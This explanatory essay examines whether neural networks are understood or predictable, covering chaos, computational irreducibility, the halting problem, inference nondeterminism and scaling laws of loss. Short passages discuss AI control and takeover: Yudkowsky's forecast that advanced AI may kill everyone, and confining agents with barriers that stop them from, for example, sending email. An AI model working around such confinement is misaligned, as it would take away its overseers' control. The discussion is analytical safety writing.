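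Zakai offers examples from chess and from ordinary language. Strong chess networks play well in positions they have never encountered, and there are far too many to memorise. Zakai also gave a language model a scene from an imaginary fantasy novel in which a soldier shouts at a man called Crevyzik to run. Asked to describe the scene in a sentence, the model correctly wrote that a soldier was urging an unresponsive man of that name to flee. The name surely appeared nowhere in the training data, and Zakai expects that any other invented name would have worked as well. The model may identify which words are names and treat them as variables, as algebra treats *x*, or it may do something more like statistics on a very large scale. Researchers have some evidence that language models handle grammar in a general way, but this is still contested and the details are unknown.

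Guest and colleagues would resist this, because they describe neural networks as "turbo-charged statistical models" that can provide only correlations. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a correlation. In the hallway, neither switch alone is correlated with the light. The light is on in half the cases when switch *a* is up, and in half the cases when it is down. A network of three units still predicts the light correctly by combining the switches. If we broaden "correlation" to cover every case in which outputs depend regularly on inputs, then a pocket calculator also provides only correlations, and the description no longer distinguishes networks from calculators.

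### Is it only the data that is unknown?

Guest and colleagues accept that people don't understand everything inside a trained network, but they say the part people don't understand is the data that the network stores in compressed form. They compare networks to databases, which hold facts about the world without understanding it. They also imagine a library that scans its documents and lets people search them with a query language. A historian using the library wants to learn about the documents and has no reason to puzzle over the paper or the query language.

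This way of thinking has a background in cognitive science. Guest and Martin (2025), in *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, distinguish between neural networks used as scientific models of the mind or brain and those used as statistical and engineering tools. If a network is a statistical tool, it is natural to think that it involves only a method, which experts know, and data, which may be full of surprises.

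Zakai replies that compression is itself something that algorithms do. A good illustration comes from Ted Chiang's 2023 essay comparing ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. If a file contained a million worked examples of arithmetic, the most effective way to compress it would probably be to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program, which could reproduce every example and also answer sums that were never in the file. Describing the compressed file as "just data" would leave out the most important fact about it, which is that it contains a program that can do arithmetic.

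The data also doesn't determine how a network will compress it. Larger networks often play better chess than smaller ones after training on the same games. A network trained only on the games of a player who looked two moves ahead might learn to do the same, or it might memorise those games and play badly in other positions. Beisbart (2026) reports in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that computer scientists still struggle to understand why some models perform so well on new data. Knowing what went into the training set would not give them the answer.

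The library comparison works because librarians know their query language. Zakai changes the example to a database of chess positions and their eventual winners. Without telling anyone, its developer makes the program follow every possible move two levels deep when a position isn't in the records, and look up the resulting positions. A user who gets an answer can't tell whether it came from the records or the search, or how deep the search went. A trained network resembles this database, except that it has no developer who could explain the feature. Calling the network's contents "data" or "algorithms" doesn't change how much anyone knows about them.

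### Billiard balls and gases

Zakai also compares understanding one part with understanding many, using the game of pool, which nobody considers mysterious. In one sense, someone who understands how a billiard ball rolls and bounces understands the whole game, even if they can't predict every shot. But physicists who knew the mechanics of single particles still had to develop statistical mechanics to understand large numbers of them.

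The pressure of a gas shows what sort of thing they learned. A particle of mass *m* that bounces between two walls a distance *L* apart, at speed *v*, hits each wall once every 2*L*/*v* seconds. Each hit reverses its motion and gives the wall a push of 2*mv*, so the average force is 2*mv* divided by 2*L*/*v*, or *mv*²/*L*. For *N* particles flying in all directions in a box of volume *V*, the pressures add up to

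pressure = *N* × *m* × (average of *v*²) / 3*V*

This follows from the rule for a single bounce, but a person could watch one ball all day without thinking of it. It explains why squeezing a gas into half the space doubles its pressure if the temperature stays the same. The example supports Zakai, since someone could fully understand the part and still have something to discover about the whole.

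The gas example is less helpful as a model of what people are missing in a neural network. The pressure formula works because it doesn't matter which particle is where. Swapping two identical particles leaves the pressure unchanged, but swapping two weights in a trained network may change its answers. An average over the weights might help someone predict a network's aggregate behavior without showing how it adds two numbers.

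Billiard balls are a closer comparison if someone arranges them carefully. In 1982 the computer scientists Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed that idealised balls, bouncing off one another and off fixed mirrors, could carry out any calculation that a digital computer can. A physicist could know exactly how every ball on such a table moves without knowing that the balls are multiplying two numbers.

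### Selling a mystery

Guest and colleagues propose an error theory, an account of why so many experts deny, mistakenly in their view, that they understand neural networks. They argue that "understanding" isn't a technical term in these discussions, and that this lets people use the word to sell AI by mystifying it. The complaint about vagueness is fair, because no discovery can disprove the claim that nobody understands a network if the speaker never says what would count as understanding it.

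The commercial motive is also real, and Zakai agrees that when the head of a start-up says "we don't understand" these models, it can be a cynical way to raise the company's value. A product sounds more powerful when its inventors say they don't understand it than when they describe it as a lot of multiplication. On *Critical AI*, Guest urges universities to push back against what the AI industry tells them, and the preprint is part of that effort.

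But a motive for saying something isn't evidence that it is false, and we only need to explain why people are wrong once somebody has shown that they are. Some people also have a motive to say that AI is understood. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US President, and later the UK Parliament, that "recent advancements" had "resolved" the black-box problem. The claim served the firm's interests as an investor because it answered advocates of safety rules. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from the companion website to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, recounts that researchers at the leading laboratories who study the insides of models publicly rejected it. The people who contradicted the firm by saying that they did not understand these systems included employees of AI companies.

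### The white-box dispute of 2023

Andreessen Horowitz's statement was part of a wider argument that year. In January 2023 Matt Welsh had written in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work". Another contributor to the magazine responded by asking what it would mean to understand one, and called deep learning a white box, the engineer's term for a device whose inner workings can be seen.

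Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose made the best-known case for the white-box view. They pointed out that developers have full read and write access to a network's weights. A developer can look up and change any number in the network, which nobody can do with the connections in a human brain. Gradient descent depends on this access. Steven Byrnes and Nate Soares replied that having access to the weights doesn't mean understanding them. Archaeologists can examine and copy every known inscription in Linear A, a script from ancient Crete, but they can't read it.

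Both sides were right about something, because they partly meant different things by "white box", much as Henry found two claims in "black box". Zakai's later dispute with Guest and colleagues was similar, but Pope and Belrose appealed to what developers can do to a network, while the preprint appeals to what developers know from having built it.

Researchers have used their access well since then, but the distinction remains. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues that the success of tools for observing networks has widened the gap between spotting a feature and knowing what the network computes with it, and has made that gap harder to notice. Cammarata is more optimistic, claiming in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights, though IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already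 Clean'* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda disputes this. Even if the claim is correct, the understanding came from many months of studying neurons after people had built the models.

### Without the word "understand"

We can test whether a dispute is only about a word by banning the word and seeing what disagreement remains. Without "understand", Guest et al. and Zakai agree on a good deal. Both accept that engineers know what arithmetic each unit does, what the network is for and what they trained it to approximate. Both also accept that nobody can foresee everything a network will do. This alone doesn't show that nobody knows how the network works, since a double pendulum is also unpredictable and we know how it works. Finally, both accept that large trained networks contain a great deal that nobody has managed to spell out.

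Most of the disagreement is about the word "understanding." The preprint uses it to mean knowledge of neural networks as a kind of machine, while Zakai uses it to mean knowledge of what a particular trained network does with its inputs. Zakai says the preprint's definition isn't wrong, but that scientists have other valid ones. Understanding comes in degrees, and people who know a network's architecture and objective have some of it. They can predict, for example, that a chatbot trained on no chess will probably play badly, but they don't know enough to predict which trap a chess network will fall into.

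Two disagreements about fact remain. One is whether trained networks follow procedures that go beyond statistical association, which researchers can investigate model by model. The other is whether anyone could ever work out a network's algorithm from its weights. The preprint discusses Leibniz, who imagined walking into a thinking machine as large as a mill and finding only parts that push one another. It holds that the gap between such parts and thought is impossible to bridge in principle, and it treats laws that would connect Marr's levels as a case of the same problem. The preprint may well be right if it means that no general law can translate every network's weights into an algorithm. But if it means that nobody can work out the algorithm of any network, the hallway light is a counterexample, and the preprint is making a stronger claim of mystery than most of the people it criticises.

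Both sides also reject the inference, which some people make, that language models might be conscious because nobody knows how they work. Zakai thinks the preprint is right to attack this inference but wrong to attack its premise as well. A person can be ignorant of how a program keeps track of the name Crevyzik without having any reason to think the program has feelings.

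## Systems that are understood but cannot be predicted in detail

Guest and colleagues used the double pendulum to argue that being surprised by a system doesn't prove we don't understand it, but analysing the pendulum takes a good deal of mathematics. With a simpler system, made up of one number and one line of arithmetic, we can work out how far ahead we can forecast and what we can still predict after the forecast fails.

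### The logistic map

The logistic map is a rule that repeatedly replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*). Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then about 0.538, 0.994 and 0.022. Biologists have used versions of it to model a population that grows while it is small and crashes when it gets too large.

Suppose somebody measures the starting value with an error of 10⁻¹⁰, or one ten-billionth. To see what happens to the error, write *x* as sin²*θ*, the square of the sine of an angle. One step of the map then gives

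4 sin²*θ* (1 − sin²*θ*) = 4 sin²*θ* cos²*θ* = sin²(2*θ*)

Each step doubles the angle, so it also doubles any error in the angle and, on average, the error in *x*. After 33 doublings, an error of 10⁻¹⁰ has grown to about 0.86. Since *x* always stays between 0 and 1, the forecast is worthless by then. An instrument that gave ten more correct digits at the start would extend the forecast by only about 33 steps.

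This is chaos, in which tiny differences in a system's starting state grow until they change its whole later course. The usual measure of it is the Lyapunov exponent, *λ*, in the formula

error after *t* steps ≈ starting error × e^(*λt*)

Small errors grow if *λ* is positive and shrink if it is negative. For the logistic map, *λ* is ln 2, or about 0.69, which means that errors double.

Doubling the angle also answers a question about the long run: how often is *x* below 0.1? That happens when the angle is within 18.43 degrees of 0 or 180. For almost every starting value, repeated doubling spreads the angle evenly over the 180 degrees after which sin² repeats. So the share of time is 36.87 out of 180, or

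(2/π) × arcsin(√0.1) ≈ 20.5%

(There are exceptions, such as 0.75, which the map sends to itself.) Someone who starts from a slightly wrong value will get the fortieth step wrong but still get the 20.5% right. The same understanding explains why detailed predictions fail and aggregate predictions succeed.

In a similar example on a much larger scale, *Prediction* (2010) describes an office containing roughly 10²⁵ air molecules, each on a chaotic path that nobody could forecast beyond a few collisions. The formula for gas pressure still works because it uses only the average of the molecules' squared speeds.

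### Rules without a shortcut

Forecasts of a chaotic system fail because nobody knows the starting state exactly. Other systems are hard to predict even for someone who knows the starting state perfectly and makes no rounding errors. The best-known example is Rule 30, which Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, found while exploring very simple programs in the 1980s. It turns a row of black and white cells into a new row. If a cell's left neighbour is white, the cell will be black in the new row if it or its right neighbour is black now. If the left neighbour is black, the cell will be black in the new row only if it and its right neighbour are both white now.

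Starting from a single black cell, and writing 1 for black and 0 for white, the first five rows are 1, 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001. The middle cells are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and the sequence continues without any obvious pattern. The straightforward way to find the millionth middle cell is to compute a million rows. Wolfram believes that no method does much better, and he calls such a process computationally irreducible. In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, Wolfram (2023) defines this as meaning that the only way to find out what the system does is in effect to go through the same computation.

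Wolfram argues for irreducibility from his own principle that nearly all systems whose behaviour isn't obviously simple can carry out equally sophisticated computations. If that is true, a mathematician trying to predict Rule 30 faster than it runs has no computational advantage over it. Wolfram's *Can AI Solve Science?* applies the same limit to any AI that people might build to make the predictions, so irreducibility, where it holds, limits machines as well as human minds. But irreducibility is hard to prove, and Wolfram relied on numerical experiments for most of the rules that look irreducible.

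Some features of an irreducible system are still easy to predict. In Rule 30, the cell just beyond the left edge of the pattern always has white cells to its left and a black one to its right, so it turns black in the next row. We therefore know that the millionth row begins with a black cell without computing the earlier rows. Wolfram calls these features pockets of reducibility and holds that every irreducible system has infinitely many.

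He also writes that people can look inside an irreducible system and follow a few steps, but can't expect a "simple human narrative" of why something happened. This seems right about a single cell far down the middle of Rule 30, whose only explanation may be the entire calculation. But Rule 30 isn't mysterious, because the whole algorithm fits into two sentences, and anyone who has read them knows how the system produces every cell. Nobody has an equivalent description of how a language model produces its output.

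### What irreducibility means for AI

Wolfram argues that if an AI's behaviour is irreducible, no set of rules can guarantee that it will "never do anything bad", because there will always be a "possibility of surprise". The only systematic way to avoid surprises is to keep the system reducible, which means giving up some of the power of computation.

Wolfram concedes that most neural networks are too shallow to be irreducible, because the input passes once through a fixed number of layers and comes out as output. ChatGPT is a harder case because it feeds the text it has already written back in as input. In 2023, Wolfram suspected that a large enough version could in some formal sense carry out any computation this way, but he thought that in practice ChatGPT did almost only shallow ones. Models now often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so more of their computation goes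 through this loop than it did then.

Irreducibility also does not rule out every guarantee. Wolfram himself says that people can be sure about the reducible features of an irreducible system. Whether "never does anything bad" could be one of those features depends on the system and on what counts as bad. It would help to know how often complicated systems have simple features that people care about, and two physicists have tried to find out for the simplest systems.

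### Coarser questions

Rule 30 is one of 256 rules that set a cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to find a large-scale description of each rule. They pointed out that physicists rarely want every detail, and that a physical model is usually correct only down to some scale.

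Their method, called coarse-graining, groups the cells into blocks of equal size and replaces each block with a single cell, using a scheme that discards information. With blocks of three cells, they looked at the result only at every third step. A coarse-graining succeeds if the new cells follow a rule of their own that gives exactly the same result as running the original rule and then coarse-graining the output.

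Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. A new cell is black if the old cell and both its neighbours were black, or if the old cell was white and exactly one neighbour was black. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and counted a block as black only when all three cells were black. The blocks follow Rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black, so black regions can only shrink.

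Under Rule 146, three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in a row, which a person can check by going through the cases. Every solid black stretch therefore loses one cell at each end at every step. After 1,000 steps, three neighbouring black cells can exist only where the first row had at least 2,003 black cells in a row. We can predict this about row 1,000 without computing the rows in between, and the prediction holds however random the rest of the row looks.

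Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 they failed to coarse-grain were Rules 30 (Wolfram's main example), 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and the versions that swap black and white. They did coarse-grain Rule 110, which can carry out any computation and was the only one of the 256 that they knew for certain to be irreducible.

The figure of 240 is less impressive than it sounds, because it counts every rule that has some smaller description, and that description may be trivial or may itself be irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld noticed that in Rule 110 the pattern 01010 can appear in the first row but never afterwards. If a scheme counts that pattern as black and everything else as white, all the blocks are white after the first row, and the prediction is perfect but, as they admit, trivial. It is a little like predicting that a language model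 will never output a token that isn't in its vocabulary. They also found richer descriptions of Rule 110, but these were complicated. One of them leaves out 1,131 of the 4,096 possible blocks of twelve cells, which still gives a rule with 2,965 colours.

The 16 failures are no more conclusive. In 2004 Israeli and Goldenfeld didn't know whether the cause was limited computing power or something deeper. Two years later, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they suspected computing power. They could try every two-colour scheme only for blocks of up to four cells, and they argued that success becomes almost certain as the blocks get larger. Rule 154 also supports their suspicion. It resisted coarse-graining even though it belongs to a class of rules with regular, repeating behaviour, so a rule can evidently resist without appearing complex.

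Even if an AI system's behavior is irreducible in detail, people may or may not be able to answer a particular coarse question about it in advance. Wolfram kept returning to irreducibility in a podcast conversation of several hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky was asking a very coarse question: where such a system would steer the world, and in particular whether anyone would survive. Irreducibility is a good reason to doubt detailed guarantees of safety, but it doesn't count for or against Yudkowsky's forecast, because someone who can't predict a single move that a system makes may or may not have other grounds for expecting a certain outcome.

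### The halting problem

Another argument that AI is unpredictable relies on theorems, which makes it look stronger. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. The proof starts by supposing that somebody has written a perfect checker. Somebody else could then write a contrary program, which takes the text of any program and uses the checker to determine whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If the checker's result is that it would stop, the contrary program runs forever. If the result is that it would run forever, the contrary program stops. The checker is therefore wrong when the contrary program is given its own text, so no perfect checker can exist.

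Henry Rice extended the result in 1953. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. One example is the property of printing "yes" at some point. For any program, a programmer can write a second one that runs the first without showing its output and then prints "yes". The second program prints "yes" if and only if the first one stops. A method for determining whether any given program will print "yes" would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

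*Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, a forum post, bases an argument about AI safety on this construction. It argues that developers must be able to predict at least some of what an AI system will do in order to give it the right values. Because no general method of prediction exists, a sufficiently advanced AI may be impossible to predict and perhaps impossible to make safe. The post acknowledges that engineers build reliable calculators even though there is also no general method for telling whether a program will behave like a calculator. But it replies that the burden of proof has shifted to developers, who would have to show that their system won't run arbitrary programs in the course of its work to guarantee that it is safe.

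The objection is stronger than the reply. The theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs. By themselves, they don't show that any particular program is unpredictable, and many programs are easy to predict, such as one that prints "yes" and then stops.

A language model with a limit on the length of its answers is also a program that always stops, because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token and writes, say, at most 1,000 tokens. If sampling is off, a person can find out whether it will use a certain word in answer to a certain question by running a copy. A computer could in principle even answer a question about all possible inputs up to a given length, since their number is finite. In practice there are too many to check. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible inputs of just ten tokens. The obstacle is the size of the search, not Turing's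 or Rice's theorem.

The theorems become relevant when the model works as an agent. For example, a program might call the model repeatedly, let it write notes to a file and read them back, and stop only when the model outputs a stop signal. If the number of calls and the size of the file are unlimited, the combination can in principle carry out any computation. No general method can then tell whether such agents will ever do a given thing. Real computers have finite memory, so an agent limited to a fixed file, with no outside input or randomness, would eventually stop or repeat itself. This helps little in practice, because a single gigabyte of memory can be in 2 to the power of 8 billion different states.

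Developers don't have to predict arbitrary agents, though, since they decide what to build. They can cap the number of steps, so that a trial run can settle the question for a known input. They can also limit what the agent can do. If the operating system works and gives an agent no way to send email, the agent won't send any, whatever it computes. A web browser fails the post's test because it runs whatever programs a page contains, but its makers can still keep those programs away from the user's files.

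Confinement of this kind works for properties that a barrier can enforce, such as sending no email. A barrier can't ensure that a model gives honest advice. Developers need some way to predict what the model will say for that, and the theorems don't establish whether one exists. One commenter on the post wrote that proving an advanced AI safe had always been hopeless and that most people working on the problem had accepted this long ago. If so, the halting problem changes less than the post suggests.

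### Why the same question gets different answers

When a chatbot gives two different answers to the same question, the usual cause is sampling, the random draw of each token. This is unrelated to irreducibility or the halting problem, and it doesn't depend on the model's size or intelligence.

Users also get different answers when they word a question differently. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which giving a model a persona to play turned 13.78% of its correct answers into wrong ones. A new wording is a new input, and the network may treat it the same way every time, so the effect isn't random. People still can't predict it, because they wouldn't expect the persona to matter and have no list of which changes do matter.

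A third cause remains even when the question is identical and sampling is off, a setting engineers call temperature zero. Most services still don't give the same text every time, because of how computers round. Imagine a computer that keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it adds 1230 and 4 first, it rounds 1234 down to 1230, then adds the other 4 and rounds down to 1230 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, then adds 1230 and rounds 1238 up to 1240. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of the additions can still change the sum.

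Many engineers blamed the chips, which do thousands of calculations in parallel and might finish them in a different order each time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, found a different cause. A service processes many users' requests together in a batch. The calculations that produce a model's answer give the same results on every run if the whole batch is the same, but the software adds numbers in a different order depending on the batch's size. That size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so some of the variation in a model's answers comes from changes in traffic.

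To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave a model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After the engineers rewrote parts of the software so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical.

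*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a model's answers can change with the number and type of chips, as well as with the batch size. The effect was especially large in models that reason at length, where a small rounding difference early in the response could lead to a different chain of thought and sometimes a different test score.

### Chaos in trained networks

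A rounding error can lead a model to write a different essay, which resembles the logistic map's sensitivity to small changes. In 2026 several groups measured how close the resemblance is. Islam and colleagues followed tiny changes to the input through the layers of two models, with 8 and 20 billion weights. The changes tended either to vanish completely or to grow very fast in the early layers. Most had no effect, but a few made the network's internal state jump.

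Whether a jump matters depends on how close the top tokens' scores are. Normally the leading token is well ahead and rounding makes no difference. For the prompt "The capital of France is", Islam and colleagues artificially adjusted the input until two tokens were almost tied, then altered it by at most 10⁻⁸ in either of two directions. The top token differed between neighbouring points on a fine grid of these changes about 16% of the time, which shows how ragged the boundary between the tokens is. More precise arithmetic didn't remove the ragged zone and only moved it to smaller changes.

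In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) compared whole texts from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights. They ran it at temperature zero and made a minute random change to the numbers that represent the prompt. In about 90% of the pairs, the two texts were identical at first, and the difference was only in the network's internal activity, where it sometimes shrank. Then at some step it changed the choice of a single token, the model read that token back as part of its input, and the texts quickly diverged.

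Two texts can't differ by less than one token, so the separation between them comes in jumps, and the formula for steady exponential growth generally fits it badly, as Jaca and colleagues acknowledge. In the logistic map, the difference between two values can be arbitrarily small and will still double. "Chaos" is therefore a looser description of ordinary text generation than of the logistic map.

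Jaca and colleagues also investigated the mechanism by limiting how many earlier tokens the model could use at each step. When it could use only the current token, the texts never diverged. With a medium-sized window, the altered prompt could move out of range before it had changed any output token, and again the texts did not diverge. When the window was large enough to keep the prompt in range, the texts consistently diverged after a delay. Attention, the part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier tokens, evidently carries the disturbance forward. The researchers could explain this much about the divergence without being able to predict either text.

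The closest match to textbook chaos comes from an unusual setup. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) fed a blend of all the tokens, weighted by their probabilities, back into the model instead of a single chosen token. If the model gives "sunny" a probability of 0.5, "cold" 0.3 and "wet" 0.2, the next input is half "sunny", three tenths "cold" and one fifth "wet". Blends can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, so a small difference can carry over to the next step without first changing which token is chosen. Some recent methods for making models reason use a similar loop.

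Jones ran the loop on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Depending on the temperature and on a constant push that Jones applied to the network's internal activity, the loop either settled into repeating text or wandered chaotically, with a positive Lyapunov exponent. Jones then ran loops in the smallest model twice, changing only how the software grouped them into batches, which affects rounding errors. The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops, but in only 7 of 192 repeating ones.

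The chaos also had a familiar structure. Replacing the 4 in the logistic map with 3.2 makes *x* eventually alternate between two values. With 3.5 it cycles through four, and with 3.55 through eight. Each doubling takes a smaller increase than the last, and the ratio between successive increases approaches 4.669, Feigenbaum's constant. Jones found the same doubling in a network with half a billion weights, and the last ratio measured was within 0.008% of the constant. Jones also used the network's derivatives to forecast how long the loop would linger near a cycle that had just disappeared, and the forecasts were right to within one iteration in 42 of 48 cases.

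A person can thus predict how a trained network moves in and out of chaos without being able to predict the text it will write during chaos. This knowledge covers the behavior of the whole loop but not the algorithms that produce the network's words. Jones cautions that ordinary sampled generation, in which the text keeps getting longer, is a different system.

### What engineers can remove

Randomness from sampling is the easiest to remove. Engineers can switch it off, or keep the variety and fix the "seed" from which the computer generates its random numbers, so that the same draws come up again. Fixing the rounding problem slows the system down. In a test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines needed 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with the standard software and 42 seconds with its best repeatable version. Even then, results may not repeat on a different chip or a new version of the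 software, because either may add the numbers in another order.

Sensitivity to wording is different, because a model without any would be useless. "Is this mushroom safe to eat?" and "Is this mushroom unsafe to eat?" differ by two letters and need opposite answers. Developers can train a model to ignore particular differences that shouldn't matter, such as a spelling mistake or a polite opening, but not all of them, because nobody can list them all.

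Even a perfectly repeatable model would not be predictable in the sense most people have in mind. Rule 30 has no randomness or rounding and gives the same millionth row every time, but someone has to compute that row before anyone knows what is in it. Similarly, a developer can run a repeatable model on a known question and be certain what answer users will get, but cannot do this for questions nobody has thought of yet. Most of the input to an agent that reads web pages and messages from strangers is also unknown in advance, and improving the arithmetic would not help its developers predict what those strangers will write.

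Repeatability is more useful for explaining what a model has already done. If an agent does something alarming, investigators can replay the run exactly, then replay it with one sentence of the input changed or one part of the network switched off. If the outcome changes, they know that their change caused it, and not a difference in how many other people were using the service.

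## Behaviour that can be predicted without being understood

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley used records of births and deaths from Breslau to make a table for estimating how likely a person of any given age was to die within a year. A seller of annuities could use the table to set prices, although nobody at the time could explain most of the deaths behind it. Halley's figures came only from counting, unlike the logistic map's long-run statistics, which follow from the rule that produces them. Much of what people can forecast about language models likewise comes from recording what the models do, without an explanation of why they do it.

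### Loss and the scaling law

The most successful forecasts are of loss, the penalty of −ln *p* for each token, averaged over a large body of text. Developers measure it on text that they have kept out of the training data. When they train networks of the same kind in larger and larger runs, the loss falls along a smooth curve, which they call a scaling law:

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

*L* is the final loss and *C* is compute, the amount of arithmetic that goes into training. Engineers find the other three numbers by fitting the curve to small training runs. The exponent *b* is negative, so more compute means less loss. The loss never falls below the constant *c*, however much compute is used, because some text, such as a stranger's phone number, is unpredictable to any reader.

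Suppose three small training runs, each with ten times the compute of the one before, end with losses of 1.50, 1.20 and 0.99. The loss dropped by 0.30 and then by 0.21, which is 0.7 times as much. If the pattern continues, the next two drops will be about 0.15 and 0.10, so a run with a hundred times the compute of the largest one should end at about 0.74. All the drops together would never exceed 1.0, so the loss would have a floor of 0.5. These losses are invented, but the ratio of 0.7 is realistic. In a survey of published scaling laws, *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives an exponent of about 0.154 for the part of the loss above the floor, which means that part shrinks by about 30% with every tenfold increase in compute.

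The calculation uses no information about what any of the networks has learned, but it can still work very well. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), engineers fitted the formula to models trained by the same methods as GPT-4 with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Shortly after GPT-4's main training run started, and without using its results, they predicted with high accuracy the model's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own computer code.

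The engineers also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, this time from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. They left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered their predictions before training ended. These predictions were accurate too. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than they expected.

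### What an average leaves open

A loss of 0.69, or ln 2, is one bit per token, the uncertainty of a coin toss. Suppose a model averages one bit of uncertainty about each token it writes. A typical text of 200 tokens then has a probability of about 2⁻²⁰⁰, or 1 in 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. Eight billion people each guessing one text per second since the Big Bang would have made fewer than 10²⁸ guesses. Someone could know the model's average uncertainty to six decimal places and still have almost no chance of predicting the text, much as a chess fan can be confident who will win a game without knowing the moves.

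The average is easier to forecast than the text because it covers millions of tokens. The model assigns a surprisingly high probability to some and a surprisingly low probability to others, and these differences largely cancel out.

An average also doesn't show where an improvement came from. Suppose one token in every thousand is the answer to a sum, and the model's probability for the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.9. The loss on that token falls from 4.61 to 0.11, but the average over all thousand tokens falls by only 0.0045. Slightly better guesses about where commas go could lower the average by as much. A model can therefore learn to add without visibly changing the loss curve, and nobody can tell from an accurate forecast of its loss whether it can add.

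### The break of 2026

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss (the loss after the first and longest stage of training). He wrote that most AI methods use intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data, a process he called "much simpler and less interpretable". He proposed that companies compare their models and set shared safety limits using perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss and so contains the same information. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the losses: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking mathematics.

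METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analysed the record of 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to it in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to early 2026. After a break in the trend in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Someone who had extended the first line by nine months would have forecast a drop of less than 0.02, but the second line gives a drop of nearly 0.12.

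Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. If a company multiplies its compute by ten at regular intervals, the drops in the example above shrink from 0.30 to 0.21 to 0.15. But the break does not show that the scaling law is false, because the law relates loss to compute for a given training method, while METR's lines relate loss to time. To predict the loss at a given date from the scaling law, a forecaster also has to guess how much compute the company will use and how much its engineers will improve the method.

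gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains the break in just this way. On this account OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but considers it the explanation that any other has to beat. If it is right, a perfectly good law gave no warning because people changed what they were training and how.

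The shape of the graph may also be partly due to how the loss was measured. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens each contain more to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is just as good. The change dates from 2024, so it can't have caused a break in 2026, but it could make the earlier decline look slower than it was. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact. The post doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it measured the loss on a small amount of text.

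Even a perfect forecast of loss would not be enough to predict how capable the models become. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and attributes nearly all of the company's progress in that period to later stages of training and to models that reason before they answer. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

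In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the ability of reasoning models whose weights are public, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Among models with equal pretraining loss, the index rose an estimated 52% as fast as it did for the best open-weight models of the day, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

In 2026 the opposite happened. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss broke with its trend while the Epoch index and a second index of capabilities did not. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output tokens. A model can improve its answer to a hard question by writing out more reasoning first, and pretraining loss doesn't measure how well it does this.

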